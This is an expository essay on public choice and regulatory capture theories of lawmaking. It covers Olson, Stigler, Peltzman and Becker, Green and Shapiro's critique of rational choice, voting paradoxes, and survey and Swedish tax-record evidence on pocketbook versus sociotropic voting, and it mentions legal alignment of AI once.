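# Testing public choice and capture theories of law: the evidence, the critics and the replies

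## What public choice and capture theories say about how laws are made

Public choice theory is the study of politics using the economist's assumption that voters, politicians and officials pursue their own interests. It took shape in the United States in the late 1950s and 1960s, mostly among economists, as a challenge to the account of government that most people learn at school. In that account, voters choose representatives, representatives pass the laws a majority wants, and agencies carry them out. Mashaw, in *Public Law and Public Choice*, contrasts this with much early public choice writing, in which legislatures and agencies mainly satisfy organised interest groups and the ambitions of the legislators and officials themselves. Capture theories overlap with this work and concern agencies in particular. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry, by its own efforts, repeatedly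 steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests.

These theories encouraged the American deregulation movement of the 1970s and 1980s. In 1991, Elhauge's *Does Interest Group Theory Justify More Intrusive Judicial Review?* listed a dozen prominent legal scholars who wanted judges to defer less to legislatures because of these theories. The theories also supply an objection to legal alignment, the proposal to design AI systems to act in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. The objection is that law is a poor source of values if organised groups write it for themselves.

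These theories depend on explaining how a small group with few votes keeps winning in a system that counts votes.

### Why the few organise and the many do not

Suppose a limit on imports costs each of 120 million households $10 and brings each of 1,000 producers $1 million. The households lose $1.2 billion in total and the producers gain $1 billion. The $200 million difference is deadweight loss, the part of the households' loss that nobody else gains. Public choice theorists expect the measure to pass even though the losers outnumber the winners by 120,000 to one. They expect this because the benefits are concentrated among a few people who each gain a great deal, while the costs are diffuse, spread over many people who each lose a little.

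Part of the reason is rational ignorance, an idea that goes back to the economist Anthony Downs. It takes time to find out about the import limit and where each candidate stands on it. One vote will almost certainly not decide the election, and the winner may not keep the promise anyway. It therefore makes sense for a household to stay ignorant rather than spend an evening on the question to protect its $10, while a producer with $1 million at stake has good reason to read the bill.

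The other part is free riding, which means benefiting from other people's efforts without contributing. The classic account is Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act together to further it, even if they are all rational and agree on the goal. Political scientists had generally assumed that they would, much as one person acts for himself. A favourable law is a collective good because, if one member of the group gets it, nobody can practicably keep it from the others, including those who did nothing.

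An example shows how strong the temptation is. Suppose winning the import limit takes a $10 million campaign, and each dollar given raises the chance of success by one ten-millionth. A producer then gets back ten cents in expected profit for every dollar contributed, while a household giving to an equally expensive counter-campaign gets back one ten-thousandth of a cent. The producer's return is 100,000 times the household's, but the producer still expects to lose 90 cents on each dollar.

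Popular versions of the theory tend to skip that last point. Olson thought producers need more than a large potential gain to organise. His example was a competitive industry that wants a tariff. He argued that its firms would no more volunteer money for a lobby than they would each cut output to prop up the market price. A lobby might still be funded by a dominant firm. If a single producer stood to gain $20 million from the import limit, it would profit even after paying for the whole campaign, and the other 999 would benefit for free. (Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.) A lobby might also be funded by an association that already sells its members something they want, such as technical information or group insurance, and uses the dues to lobby. Each producer's share of the $10 million campaign is $10,000, or one per cent of what it stands to gain, so the association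 needs only modest leverage to collect it. Each household's share of a counter-campaign is about eight cents, and collecting it from 120 million households would cost at least that much per household.

Olson considered two objections. The first was that a rational member might contribute for fear that others would drop out if he did. Olson replied that in a large group nobody notices one missing subscription, so nobody reacts to it. The second was that loyalty and ideology might lead people to contribute when self-interest does not. Olson replied that even the nation state, which can draw on patriotism, a shared culture and the need for public order, has to fund itself with compulsory taxes. This is a good answer about money on that scale, but it is less decisive about politics, where people do give time and small sums to causes that bring them nothing, and where a cause may need far less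 than an army does.

In this literature, as Elhauge explains, a group is "small" if it has few members who decide independently, whatever their wealth. Five corporations with a million shareholders between them are a small group, because each corporation can act without asking its shareholders to volunteer. Elhauge also shows why free riding matters for pluralism, the view that democracy works through bargaining among many competing groups and that this can be a legitimate way to make law. A pluralist can treat a group's effort as a rough measure of how much its members care. If large groups systematically make less effort than their members' concern would warrant, the measure understates that concern.

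The producers win a rent, which is income above what a competitive market would pay, created here by a law or rule. Spending resources to obtain or keep rents is called rent seeking. Gordon Tullock pointed out in 1967 that this spending is itself a social cost. The lobbyists, lawyers and executives who fight over the $1 billion could have made something useful instead, and this loss is added to the $200 million of deadweight loss. In principle, rivals might spend most of a rent's value competing for it, though Tullock later puzzled over how little firms spend on campaigns.

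### Stigler, Peltzman and Becker

Olson explained who would ask for favourable laws but said less about why politicians would grant them. That question became the subject of the economic theory of regulation, a series of models in which groups get regulation in return for political support. The series begins with George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*. Stigler wrote that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although readers have associated the two ever since.

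Stigler argued that an industry can use the state's power to coerce, which no firm has, to seek four kinds of help: a cash subsidy, a barrier against new competitors, measures that hinder substitutes or encourage complementary products, and official price-fixing. An industry with political power will usually prefer control over entry to cash, because new firms would enter the industry to share a subsidy. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He saw the political party as the seller of these benefits, which it provides in exchange for votes and resources: campaign contributions, fund-raising and jobs for party workers.

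Stigler described the political bargain without algebra, but it can be written as a simple condition. Let G be what a rule is worth to a group, and C what the group must spend to learn about the rule, organise and win over a party. The group can bid G − C, and the highest positive bid wins. In the import example, the producers can bid $1 billion less a $10 million campaign, or $990 million. If each household must spend $15 worth of time to understand the issue and act on it, the public's bid is $1.2 billion less $1.8 billion, or −$600 million, so the producers win even though the public has more at stake.

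Stigler's evidence was more suggestive than conclusive. In the early 1930s American states set weight limits on lorries, which were taking business from the railways. Stigler found higher limits where farmers owned many lorries, where railway hauls were long (so that lorries competed with them less), and where the roads were good. These variables accounted for about half of the variation among states in the limits for four-wheel lorries and about a quarter for six-wheel ones. He included road quality because the public would worry about damage to highways, so even this test allowed for the influence of an ordinary public interest. Stigler acknowledged that a second set of regressions, on when states began to license occupations, gave weaker results, with more than half of the coefficients not statistically significant.

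He also qualified his famous sentence, conceding that some regulation plainly hurts the industry concerned, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey. Small firms use politics to gain a larger share than the market would give them. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, and the largest 3.8 per cent. Outsiders also have influence, as when towns stop a railway from closing a line that loses money. Richard Posner used a similar case against the theory. Baily (1989), in *Summary of the Papers*, recounts his objection that regulators forced railways to keep running passenger trains the companies wanted to abandon, which would be odd if the railways had captured the regulators.

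Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned such awkward details into a prediction. His politician maximises a majority, M:

M = n·f − (N − n)·h

Here N is the number of voters, n is the number who benefit from the regulation, f is the probability that a beneficiary gives support, and h is the probability that a loser actively opposes. Both probabilities depend on how much each person gains or loses. Enlarging the favoured group adds potential supporters but reduces each member's gain, so each is less likely to give support. Taking more from the losers funds larger benefits but leads more of them to oppose. The politician stops at the point where transferring another dollar would lose as much support as it gains.

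For an industry whose price the regulator controls, the condition becomes:

M_π · π_p = −M_p

The left side is the support the politician gains from producers by raising the price slightly, which equals the extra profit (π_p) times the support each dollar of profit earns (M_π). The right side is the support the politician loses among consumers from the same rise. The regulated price will therefore stay below the one a monopolist would choose, as long as consumers resist at all.

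The reason is that a small price cut from the monopoly level barely reduces profit. Imagine a product that costs nothing to make, with buyers taking 5 million units at the monopoly price of $5 and 5.1 million at $4.90. The price cut reduces profit from $25 million to $24.99 million, so producers lose $10,000, while consumers gain about $505,000. A politician who refused that trade would give up votes. By the same reasoning, politicians do favours for particular consumers, such as the passengers on Posner's unwanted trains, whenever their support is easy to win.

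Peltzman drew some testable predictions from this. Regulators should lean towards producers in depressions and towards consumers in booms. Regulation should be more common in industries that are naturally monopolistic or naturally competitive than in those in between, because moving the price away from either extreme offers a larger political gain. This helps to explain why governments regulated both telephones and taxis but, as Peltzman acknowledged, not why they left so much competitive retailing and manufacturing alone. He also found that, contrary to one of Stigler's intuitions, higher organising costs do not necessarily shrink the winning group, because they change how much it is worth spending to quiet the opposition.

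Gary Becker's 1983 model moved attention from the politician to the contest. Groups spend money on pressure, and policy follows from the balance between them. Each group keeps spending until the last dollar of pressure brings back one dollar:

(gain to the group from a small shift in policy) × (shift bought by one more dollar) = 1

The larger the deadweight loss from a subsidy, the more reason the losers have to fight it. If giving producers $1 costs everyone else $1.05, the losers have only slightly more at stake than the winners, but if it costs them $2, they have twice as much at stake. Bullock (2008), in *Simulating the Effects of Supply and Demand Elasticities on Political-Economic Equilibrium*, quotes Becker's proposition: "An increase in deadweight cost reduces the equilibrium subsidy." It follows that policies that raise efficiency are more likely to be adopted than policies that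 lower it. In this model, governments can therefore correct market failures even if nobody is acting out of public spirit.

In Bullock's worked example, a production subsidy that gives farmers $60 costs consumers and taxpayers a net $80 when farm output responds moderately to price. When output responds more strongly, the same $60 costs them $98.25, because the subsidy draws in more resources that were worth more elsewhere. Bullock suggests this may be why governments support crop prices more often than pencil prices. Crop output cannot expand very far because land is limited, while pencil output can expand easily.

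In Bullock's example, which uses invented but plausible-looking numbers, producers spend $50.15 to win a subsidy worth $34.55 to them. Their opponents spend $41.27 and lose another $41.93 to the policy. Both sides would be better off with no political spending and no subsidy, but neither can safely stop spending, since the other's spending would then push policy against it. Their combined spending of $91 is about twelve times the deadweight loss from the subsidy. The example illustrates Tullock's point about rent seeking and seriously qualifies the optimistic reading of Becker, in which competition among groups keeps waste down.

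Acemoglu and Robinson (2001) argue in *Inefficient Redistribution* that a group may want a wasteful transfer because it protects the group's future power. For example, farmers whose influence depends on their numbers may do better from price subsidies, which keep people in farming, than from cheaper help that lets them leave.

### Which laws the theories expect

The import limit is only one kind of law. The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies into four types by whether their benefits and their costs are concentrated or diffuse. The table gives Wilson's names for the types and the predictions that Michael Hayes built on Wilson's scheme in 1981, as Mashaw summarises them.

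| | Benefits concentrated | Benefits diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs diffuse** | Client politics: many such laws pass, for example local spending projects | Majoritarian politics: little happens, even where the public would gain a lot |
| **Costs concentrated** | Interest-group politics: legislators avoid the choice or pass it to an agency, for example labour law | Entrepreneurial politics: legislators do nothing, or pass a ringing statute and starve the agency that must enforce it, for example environmental law |

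The bottom right-hand cell holds broad-interest laws, which spread their gains over the public and impose their costs on an organised group. These laws are the hardest for the theories to explain, because Olson expected the people who would benefit not to organise. Wilson was less pessimistic about them than Hayes. His word "entrepreneurial" refers to a politician or campaigner who makes a career of the issue and so has a private reason to do the organising. Mashaw notes that Olson's logic allows for such a person.

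A law passed through client politics can become a case of entrepreneurial politics when someone tries to repeal it. Once the import limit is in force, any reform would concentrate losses on the producers. Joskow and Noll (1981), in *Regulation in Theory and Practice*, saw this in the fight over deregulation. They added that uncertainty about who will lose, and how much, helps the organised side frighten others into joining it. This is one source of status-quo bias, the tendency of existing policy to survive attempts to change it.

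### The claims that evidence can test

People often accept or reject the whole package at once. It contains at least five separate claims, and they need different kinds of evidence.

1. Voters are self-interested. If so, people's views on a policy should track what it does to their own finances, at least when they know what it does.
2. Legislators trade their votes for support. In the standard models they want re-election above all, so conviction should explain little once one knows who can help or hurt them at the polls.
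3. Money buys policy. The money may take the form of campaign contributions, speaking fees or the prospect of a job. It has to change what the government does, and gifts to legislators who already agreed would not show that.
4. Organised groups beat broad ones. Broad-interest laws should be rare, or should wither after they pass.
5. Agencies serve those they regulate. Theorists disagree about the mechanism here. Some have officials pursuing bigger budgets or better jobs, while others have them obeying legislators who have already made a deal with the industry.

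One of these claims can be false while the others are true. Voters might care mostly about the good of the country but know nothing about import limits, and the producers would still win. Campaign money might have almost no effect while an industry gets its way because it employs many people in the right districts. An honest legislature could write a good statute that an agency later distorts. So even solid proof that legislators vote their consciences would leave a good part of the theory standing. Proof that one agency served its industry would be weak evidence about how statutes get passed.

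This set of claims also has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, legislators and agencies systematically supply law to the highest bidder, and the public interest prevails only by coincidence. Stigler's best-known sentence is closer to this version, as is the interest group theory that Elhauge sets out to examine what lawyers had built on it. In the weak version, organised groups have an advantage, and its size varies from one issue to another. Peltzman and Becker had moved a good distance towards the weak version by 1983. In their models, consumers get some benefit, opposition affects the outcome, and waste carries a political penalty.

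The weak version is more plausible but harder to test, because almost any outcome is consistent with an edge that varies. It is useful only if the conditions that affect the edge are specified in advance. The models suggest that the edge should be larger when the beneficiaries are few and each has a lot at stake, when the cost is hard for ordinary people to see, when no other organised group is paying it, and when the transfer wastes little.

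## Whether the theories can be tested: Green and Shapiro's critique and the replies

In *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994), the political scientists Donald Green and Ian Shapiro argued that researchers across much of their discipline rarely said what evidence would count against their theories. They were criticizing rational choice theory, a family of models that explain politics by assuming that individuals choose the best available means to their goals. Public choice theory belongs to this family. Green and Shapiro accepted the use of mathematical models and agreed that rational calculation often plays a part in politics, but they argued that political scientists had learned little from the models. They said that theorists had left many of their conjectures untested, and that most of their tests had failed or had confirmed what everybody already knew.

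In *La política explicada por la teoría de la elección racional*, an article about their book published the same year, Green and Shapiro blame the ambition to find one theory for all of politics. A researcher with that ambition asks how rational choice could explain an event, when it would be better to ask what does explain it.

### How a theory escapes its tests

One fault is that theorists often start from something they already know and work backwards to assumptions under which rational people would produce it. Even a genuine fact cannot test a theory built to produce it. Richard McKelvey and Raymond Riezman worked backwards in this way from two supposed facts about legislatures: sitting members win re-election easily, and members gain power with seniority. In their model, legislators adopt a seniority system and voters then re-elect every incumbent. Green and Shapiro reply that neither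 fact holds generally. Re-election rates in Congress vary a great deal, the seniority system has been stronger in some periods than in others, and statistical studies had found no sign that seniority helps incumbents win.

Another fault is making predictions too vague to fail. Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer gave pairs of people $14 to divide. If a pair could not agree, one player would get $12 and the other nothing. Agreement added only $2, and the standard solution splits that $2 equally, giving the players $13 and $1. The theory predicts that the favoured player will never accept less than $12. Yet when a coin toss decided who was favoured, every pair split the money evenly, so each favoured player gave up $5. A defender of the theory can answer that the sum was too small, the players misunderstood the game, the favoured player feared revenge, or the players would have behaved as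 predicted with practice. Any of these might be true, but without a way to measure them, a defender can use them to explain away any result.

Evidence about free riding can also be read both ways. Referendum campaigns collect millions of dollars in small donations. This can count as evidence for Olson, because the donations are tiny compared with what the public has at stake, or against him, because a purely self-interested person would give nothing.

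A third fault is selecting evidence to fit the theory. Green and Shapiro thought this was perhaps most obvious in work on regulation and bureaucracy, where the ideological stakes are high, but their examples come from Congress. Mathew McCubbins reported that federal data for 1929–1988 strongly supported his theory that deficits grow when different parties control the two houses. That happened only twice in those sixty years, and both times there was an obvious alternative explanation. The first was at the end of Herbert Hoover's presidency, when tax revenue had collapsed, and the second was under Ronald Reagan, when supply-side economics arrived. Theorists had also repeatedly cited the House votes on the Powell Amendment, a change to a 1956 school-building bill, as a case of members backing an amendment they disliked in order to defeat the bill. Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers re-examined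 the record and found that earlier accounts had omitted or distorted facts that did not fit.

The last fault is narrowing the theory's domain whenever it fails. Richard Posner argued that criminal law develops to maximise wealth. He could not explain laws against prostitution and drug use, so he set those aside and kept the theory for the rest of criminal law. Green and Shapiro compare this to a physicist who learns that red apples do not fall and decides to apply the theory of gravity only to other objects. Scientists may limit a theory, for example by setting aside air resistance when they compare falling bodies, but they must state the limiting condition and be able to check whether it holds.

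### Why anyone votes

Voter turnout is the best-known embarrassment for the theory. Riker and Ordeshook (1968), in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, took up the conclusion of earlier writers that voting usually costs more than it returns. Their formula for the net reward of voting, R, is:

R = pB − C + D

Here p is the probability that one vote decides the election, B is what the voter gains if the preferred candidate wins, C is the time and trouble of voting, and D is the satisfaction of doing one's civic duty.

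If we leave D out for now and assume that p is 1 in 10 million, B is $10,000 and C is $10, then pB is a tenth of a cent and R is $0.001 − $10, or −$9.999. To break even, the voter would need a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the election, or a personal stake of $100 million. By this calculation almost everybody should stay at home, yet a large share of the electorate votes in any important election.

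Some theorists tried to repair the result without D. If everybody else stayed at home, a single vote would decide the election, so it cannot be rational for everyone to abstain. Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal used this reasoning to build a model in which some people do vote. Ginsburg (2002), in *Ways of Criticizing Public Choice*, notes that the model is weak because it assumes voters know what voting costs other people.

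Adding D removes the difficulty, because a person now votes whenever D is more than $9.999. But if the only evidence for someone's sense of duty is that they voted, then those who voted had a high D, those who abstained had a low one, and any level of turnout fits the formula. The self-interested part, pB, also contributes only $0.001 of the $10 needed to get the voter to the polls, and duty supplies the rest.

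Ordeshook (2006), in a commentary also called *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, answered the charge of tautology with a comparison. Nobody complains that it is circular to explain a visit to a restaurant by a rumbling stomach, so why complain about a private taste for voting? The comparison helps him less than it seems to. Hunger is a good explanation because an observer can find out about it separately, by asking when the person last ate, and because it predicts other behaviour. A sense of duty could pass the same test if researchers measured it before the election and used it to predict who would vote. (What moves voters once they are at the polls is a separate question, with its own evidence.)

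Ordeshook also recalled that his and Riker's original purpose was to show that people respond to how close an election is, although he admitted that their data on this were weak. Bernard Grofman defended the theory along similar lines, arguing that it correctly predicts lower turnout in bad weather even if it has trouble explaining why people vote at all.

The defence that the theory explains changes at the margin gives the formula some content. Suppose that the value people place on their duty to vote is spread evenly between $0 and $20, and that about half of them vote. If rain adds $1 to the cost of voting, turnout falls by five percentage points. If the race becomes 100 times closer, pB rises from a tenth of a cent to ten cents, and turnout rises by only half a point. A ten-point jump in close races would therefore need another explanation, such as parties working harder to bring people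 out.

Green and Shapiro preferred tests of this kind to tests of exact predictions, but they objected to switching between the two. People may vote less when voting takes more effort, yet still vote when the effort outweighs the benefit. If a defender can turn to the marginal prediction whenever the absolute one fails, tests will almost never refute the whole theory.

A more radical defence treats the turnout result as a calculation of what people gain from voting, not a prediction of whether they will vote. Levesque (2004), in *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theories, a Mistaken Diagnosis?*, compares voting with buying a lottery ticket, which loses money on average even though many people buy one. That is correct, but a result defended this way no longer predicts behaviour. The theories of Stigler, Peltzman and Becker are about what politicians and groups will do, and a theory that only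 calculates what they would gain from their actions cannot show that organised groups get the laws they want.

The paradox matters for lawmaking because rational ignorance also depends on p being tiny. If duty takes people to the polls, it may also lead some of them to read about the candidates. Green and Shapiro point out that theorists could think of other reasons for voters' ignorance and had not shown that the low value of a single vote was the correct explanation. But the reason for voters' ignorance makes little difference in the case of the import limit, because households that have never heard of it cannot oppose it.

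### The replies

*Critical Review* devoted a double issue to the book, and Jeffrey Friedman edited the issue into *The Rational Choice Controversy* (1996). The volume contains thirteen essays by scholars on several sides and a rejoinder by Green and Shapiro. Johnson's separate review, *How Not to Criticize Rational Choice Theory* (1996), states most fully the objection that only a better theory can defeat a theory.

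Johnson grants that there is "a kernel of truth" in the complaint, since the theory had developed much further than the testing. But he treats rational choice as a research tradition, and he thinks researchers can judge a tradition only against a rival one. The theories within it share only a thin idea of rationality, that people pursue consistent goals efficiently. To get a usable model, a theorist has to add assumptions about people's particular goals, information and attitudes to risk. Because these assumptions vary, two models can give opposite predictions. When a model fails, the sensible response is to ask which of the added assumptions misdescribed the situation.

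He also finds a contradiction in Green and Shapiro's complaint about narrowed domains. To say in advance where rational choice will and will not work, a critic needs an account of which causes operate where, and that would be the kind of general theory they distrust. The objection is fair, but it weakens their hopes for political science more than their verdict about existing tests. A critic doesn't need a general theory of deficits to show that a study of two episodes proves little.

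Johnson illustrated his point with research by Green and a colleague on white Americans' opposition to court-ordered school busing. Self-interest had little to do with people's opinions but did help to predict who joined protests. Johnson thought it a weak explanation that people think differently in the two situations, and offered an alternative that he called only a sketch. He suggested that giving an opinion takes little effort, may impress friends and family, and may reflect a fear that the government will interfere with one's own family next. This is plausible, but it is also a good example of what worried Green and Shapiro, because it explains an awkward finding as rational behavior by adding three motives that nobody had measured.

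In their essay for the volume, Ferejohn and Satz argue that Green and Shapiro underrate unification, which means bringing many facts under one explanation. People act on intentions throughout social life, so it is reasonable to think that a theory of intentional choice is general. They add that the theory may be only partly universal, with the same mechanism operating only within certain kinds of choice. This position is much more modest than the one Green and Shapiro attacked, and it leaves open whether lawmaking is one of those kinds.

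Green and Shapiro anticipated several of these objections in their 1994 article. Defenders of rational choice liked to cite the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who observed that physicists did not abandon Newton's theory whenever a planet's motion seemed to contradict it. Green and Shapiro answer that physicists had reason to be patient because Newton's theory had already explained a great deal, while rational choice had no such record in politics. They add that those who appeal to Lakatos should meet his condition for accepting a new theory, which is that it explain what its rivals explained and also lead to new facts.

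Green and Shapiro answer the demand for an alternative by saying that rival explanations of particular events already exist, based on social norms, culture, psychology and institutions, and that there may be no single theory that covers riots, coalitions and election campaigns. Critics also complain that no theory could meet their standards. Green and Shapiro concede that other grand theories, such as Marxism, would do equally badly, but they point to more limited studies that succeed. Morris Fiorina, for example, predicted that more Democrats would win seats in American state legislatures once higher pay and longer sessions made the work a full-time career. He tested this against the rival idea that growing public spending attracts liberals into government, and the data favoured his explanation.

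Ginsburg offers better evidence that public choice theorists can revise their theory when its predictions fail. In laboratory games where each player does best by giving nothing to a common fund, people begin by giving part of what they have. They give more after talking face to face, even if no promise is binding. Yet in the last round of repeated games, over 70 per cent give nothing. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues studied shared fisheries, forests and fields, and found that groups that keep cooperating usually have ways to monitor one another and punish cheats. In one Turkish fishery, the fishers draw lots for sites and then rotate, so each has a reason to guard the good sites they will later use. Olson's unqualified prediction was too pessimistic, but the revised theory specifies conditions for cooperation that researchers can look for elsewhere.

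The dispute had eased by 2010. Hindmoor (2010), in *'Major Combat Operations Have Ended'?*, concludes that changes in how theorists practised and defended rational choice, along with wider changes in social science, had created more common ground. The research he cites includes models of voters with limited reasoning ability, detailed case histories that incorporate formal models, and field experiments on political behaviour, a method Green helped to develop. Green and Shapiro's 1994 verdict is therefore a poor guide to later studies, each of which needs to be judged separately.

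### What the critique reaches

Green and Shapiro reviewed work on turnout, collective action, legislatures and electoral competition. Regulation was not one of their main subjects, but they described the evidence on how often rent seeking occurs as contradictory. They also criticised those who drew policy advice from this evidence, such as Dennis Mueller, who concluded that the best way to avoid rent seeking is not to create the regulations and agencies that lead to it.

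The critique therefore gives less reason to trust public choice and capture theories, but it does not show that legislation serves the public, because a badly designed study may still have reached the right answer. The failures also do not consistently favour one political side. If people join causes more readily than Olson expected, consumers can organise more easily, but so can the thousand producers who want the import limit.

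### What a fair test requires

Suppose the import limit passes, and an observer concludes that the producers must have been powerful. If the only evidence of their power is that they won, the argument is circular, like explaining voting by a sense of duty that is inferred from the voting itself. A fair test measures a group's strength beforehand, by the number of firms, the stake of each and the money they have raised. Similarly, a study of legislators' motives needs a measure of ideology that isn't just a summary of the votes it is supposed to explain, and scholars dispute how to get one.

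The choice of cases matters just as much, because a researcher who studies only industries with favourable laws will find industry influence in every case. The sample should also include protections that industries wanted but failed to get and, as far as possible, those they never sought because they saw no hope of success.

The theory also needs to be tested against a credible alternative. Showing that votes are not random proves little, and Green and Shapiro compare defeating so weak a rival to an American military victory over Grenada. A credible alternative is that legislators believed the limit would save jobs, or that their constituents wanted it out of national pride. The test then has to use cases where the explanations predict different results. Peltzman's prediction that regulators favour producers in depressions is a weak test because a regulator who cared only about the public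 might do the same to prevent unemployment.

Researchers should say beforehand what result would count against the theory and how large an effect it requires. A contribution that changes one vote in a hundred somewhat supports the weak version of public choice but counts against the strong one. If researchers revise the theory after it fails a test, they need new evidence to test the revision. Peltzman's model can accommodate the unwanted passenger trains that troubled Posner, but the same trains can't also be used as evidence for the model.

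The same rules apply to anyone who explains laws as the result of public spirit. Good intentions are as easy to attribute after the event as selfish ones, and a law that helps the public may have passed because an organised group also stood to gain.

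## Surveys and voting data: do people vote for their own economic interest?

In American elections, the president's party tends to do well in good times and badly in recessions. Two kinds of voting could produce this pattern. In pocketbook voting, people vote according to their own household's economic situation, as the self-interested voter of public choice theory would. In sociotropic voting, they vote according to how they think the country as a whole is doing. Election totals would look much the same either way, so researchers turned to surveys that record each person's circumstances as well as their vote.

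### What the surveys found

Kinder and Kiewiet (1979), in *Economic Discontent and Political Behavior*, used surveys covering American congressional elections from 1956 to 1976. Respondents who were unhappy with their finances, or who had recently experienced unemployment, were not much inclined to vote against the president's party. Judgements about the national economy predicted votes much better, especially opinions about which party would manage it better and, to a lesser extent, opinions about recent business conditions. Neither kind of opinion was closely related to the respondents' own economic troubles.

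In *Sociotropic Politics* (1981), Kinder and Kiewiet looked further for pocketbook voting and found little evidence of it. People whose experience of unemployment worsened between 1972 and 1974 were somewhat more likely to switch to the Democrats. Personal unemployment also seemed to affect presidential votes in 1972 and 1976, but the 1976 effect disappeared once they controlled for age, race, sex and socio-economic status. Hardship did not increase turnout and, if anything, slightly reduced it.

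A problem with Kinder and Kiewiet's strongest predictor is that asking people which party is better at running the economy comes close to asking which party they prefer. They allowed for whether respondents called themselves Democrats, Republicans or independents, but not for how strongly. Their reason was that economic discontent might weaken someone's attachment to a party, and controlling for that would hide part of the effect they were looking for.

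Sears, Lau and colleagues (1980), in *Self-Interest vs. Symbolic Politics in Policy Attitudes and Presidential Voting*, used a 1976 survey to study opinions on unemployment, national health insurance, school busing, and law and order. For each issue, they compared the effect of people's short-term personal stake with that of their "symbolic attitudes", meaning long-standing outlooks such as party loyalty and liberal or conservative ideology. Personal stakes had very little effect on which policies people wanted or how they voted, while symbolic attitudes had a much larger effect. *Self-Interest, Symbolic Attitudes, and Support for Public Policy* (2009) repeated the comparison for guaranteed jobs and health insurance, using surveys from 1972 to 2004, and symbolic attitudes still predicted opinions far better.

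Kinder and Kiewiet took great pains to avoid saying that voters are altruistic, as Lockerbie points out, but many readers drew that conclusion anyway. A selfish voter might watch the national economy because it is a better guide to the government's competence, and so to the voter's own future income, than one family's bad year. The theory also doesn't strictly require narrow selfishness, since Downs allowed that people can benefit from helping others. But if every concern for others counts as self-interest, the theory no longer predicts that people will vote for their own economic interest.

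### Why a survey can miss pocketbook voting

In *The Ecological Fallacy Revisited*, a 1981 working paper that became a well-known article in 1983, Kramer argued that the surveys could not settle whether people vote for their own economic interest. For example, a government might mishandle the economy and cost every household $1,000. One voter also gets a $5,000 promotion, and another retires and loses $20,000. Both blame the government for the $1,000, and it loses the election. But a survey compares the two voters with each other, and because both lost the $1,000 that decided the election, the only differences it can pick up are the promotion and the retirement.

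Kramer wrote this as two equations:

v = a + β·g

y = g + e

Here v is a person's support for the government, a is their political leaning apart from economics, g is the change in their income that the government caused, and β is how strongly their support responds to that change. The researcher can't observe g. Survey answers give only y, the total change in income, which also includes e, the effect of promotions, retirements, inheritances and other events the government didn't cause.

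In his worked example, β is 0.5, so a government that raised everyone's income by 10 per cent would gain five points of support. Government accounts for a tenth of the variance in individual income changes. Political leanings have a standard deviation of 25 points, and income changes one of 5 percentage points, which gives a ratio of 5. The survey estimate is then:

estimate = 0.5 × 0.10 + 5r = 0.05 + 5r

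Here r is the correlation between people's political leanings and their income changes that year. Even if r stays between −0.05 and 0.05, the estimate can fall anywhere from −0.20 to 0.30 when the true figure is 0.5. The sign of r may also change from one election to the next, because booms tend to help poorer voters, who lean Democratic, and recessions tend to hurt them. Kramer's model therefore predicts weak results that vary widely between elections, which is what researchers had found.

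He thought national figures from a series of elections would do better, because promotions and retirements largely cancel out across millions of people. If government caused half of the variance in average income changes, the estimate would be 0.25, which is too low but has the right sign and is a usable guide to the true effect.

Kramer also objected to the evidence for sociotropic voting. All voters in an election face the same national economy, so if two of them rate it differently, the difference must come from the voters. One likely reason is that supporters of the government see the economy more favourably. Ratings of the economy would then correlate with votes even if everybody voted purely on their own income.

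This is a strong argument about method, but the numbers in the example are assumptions. Kramer showed that surveys could miss a large pocketbook effect, but he didn't show that one existed. His preferred national figures can't separate the two kinds of voting either, since both predict that governments lose votes in recessions. Kramer acknowledged this, and thought it likely that American voters respond to the general welfare to some degree.

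Bai and Federico later answered part of the second objection in *Retrospective Economic Judgments Predict Individual-Level Changes in Vote Preference in the US* by following the same people over time. In two studies, people's views of the national economy helped predict later changes in their vote. Fixed party loyalty can't easily explain this result, although party loyalty also predicted changes.

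### Swedish tax records

Healy, Persson and Snowberg (2017), in *Digging into the Pocketbook*, used survey respondents' actual incomes, which earlier researchers lacked. The Swedish statistics agency matched its 2010 election survey, with 2,736 interviews, to official records of each household's income after taxes and benefits. The survey asked respondents to rate, on five-point scales, whether the country's economy and their own finances had improved or worsened over the past year.

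Taken at face value, the survey answers suggested sociotropic voting, as they do in America. Among people in stable households, rating the national economy one step higher raised the chance of voting for the government by about 18 percentage points, while rating personal finances one step higher raised it by only about 5. The researchers then used the tax records to predict each person's answer about their own finances, and replaced the answer with the prediction. This removes much of the error from poor memory, vague wording and party bias. The effect of personal finances rose to about 22 points, and the effect of the national economy fell slightly, to 15.

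The 22-point estimate has a margin of error of roughly 18 points either way, so it does not show that personal finances mattered more, but it does show how badly the raw answers can understate their effect. The prediction used people's level of income as well as the recent change. Richer Swedes lean to the right, and the government was centre-right, so some of the 22 points may reflect a lasting difference between richer and poorer voters rather than a reaction to the past year.

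The tax records also made it possible to measure party bias. Among people with the same income history, government supporters gave more positive answers than opponents to both questions, but the gap was about twice as large for the national economy. Part of what looked like concern for the country was therefore party loyalty. National judgements also partly reflected how the economy was doing, since people who knew more about politics rated it more highly, and Sweden had by then come through the world recession better than most countries.

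Precise income records alone do not answer Kramer's objection, because they do not separate income changes caused by policy from those caused by events such as promotions. Healy and colleagues came closer by examining all four years of the government's term. The four governing parties cut taxes on earnings soon after winning in 2006, mainly benefiting low- and middle-income workers. Income changes in that first year predicted votes in 2010 better than changes in any later year. Voters seemed to reward the government for the tax cut without blaming it for their losses in the recession.

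The low- and middle-income workers who gained from the tax cut were not the government's traditional voters, so existing support for the government does not seem to fully explain the pattern. The pattern was weaker but still present when the researchers took account of how people had voted in 2006. The result is surprising because Swedes in an accompanying experiment, who rated made-up graphs of income growth, gave by far the most weight to the final year. People may judge a government's record differently when it has affected their own pay.

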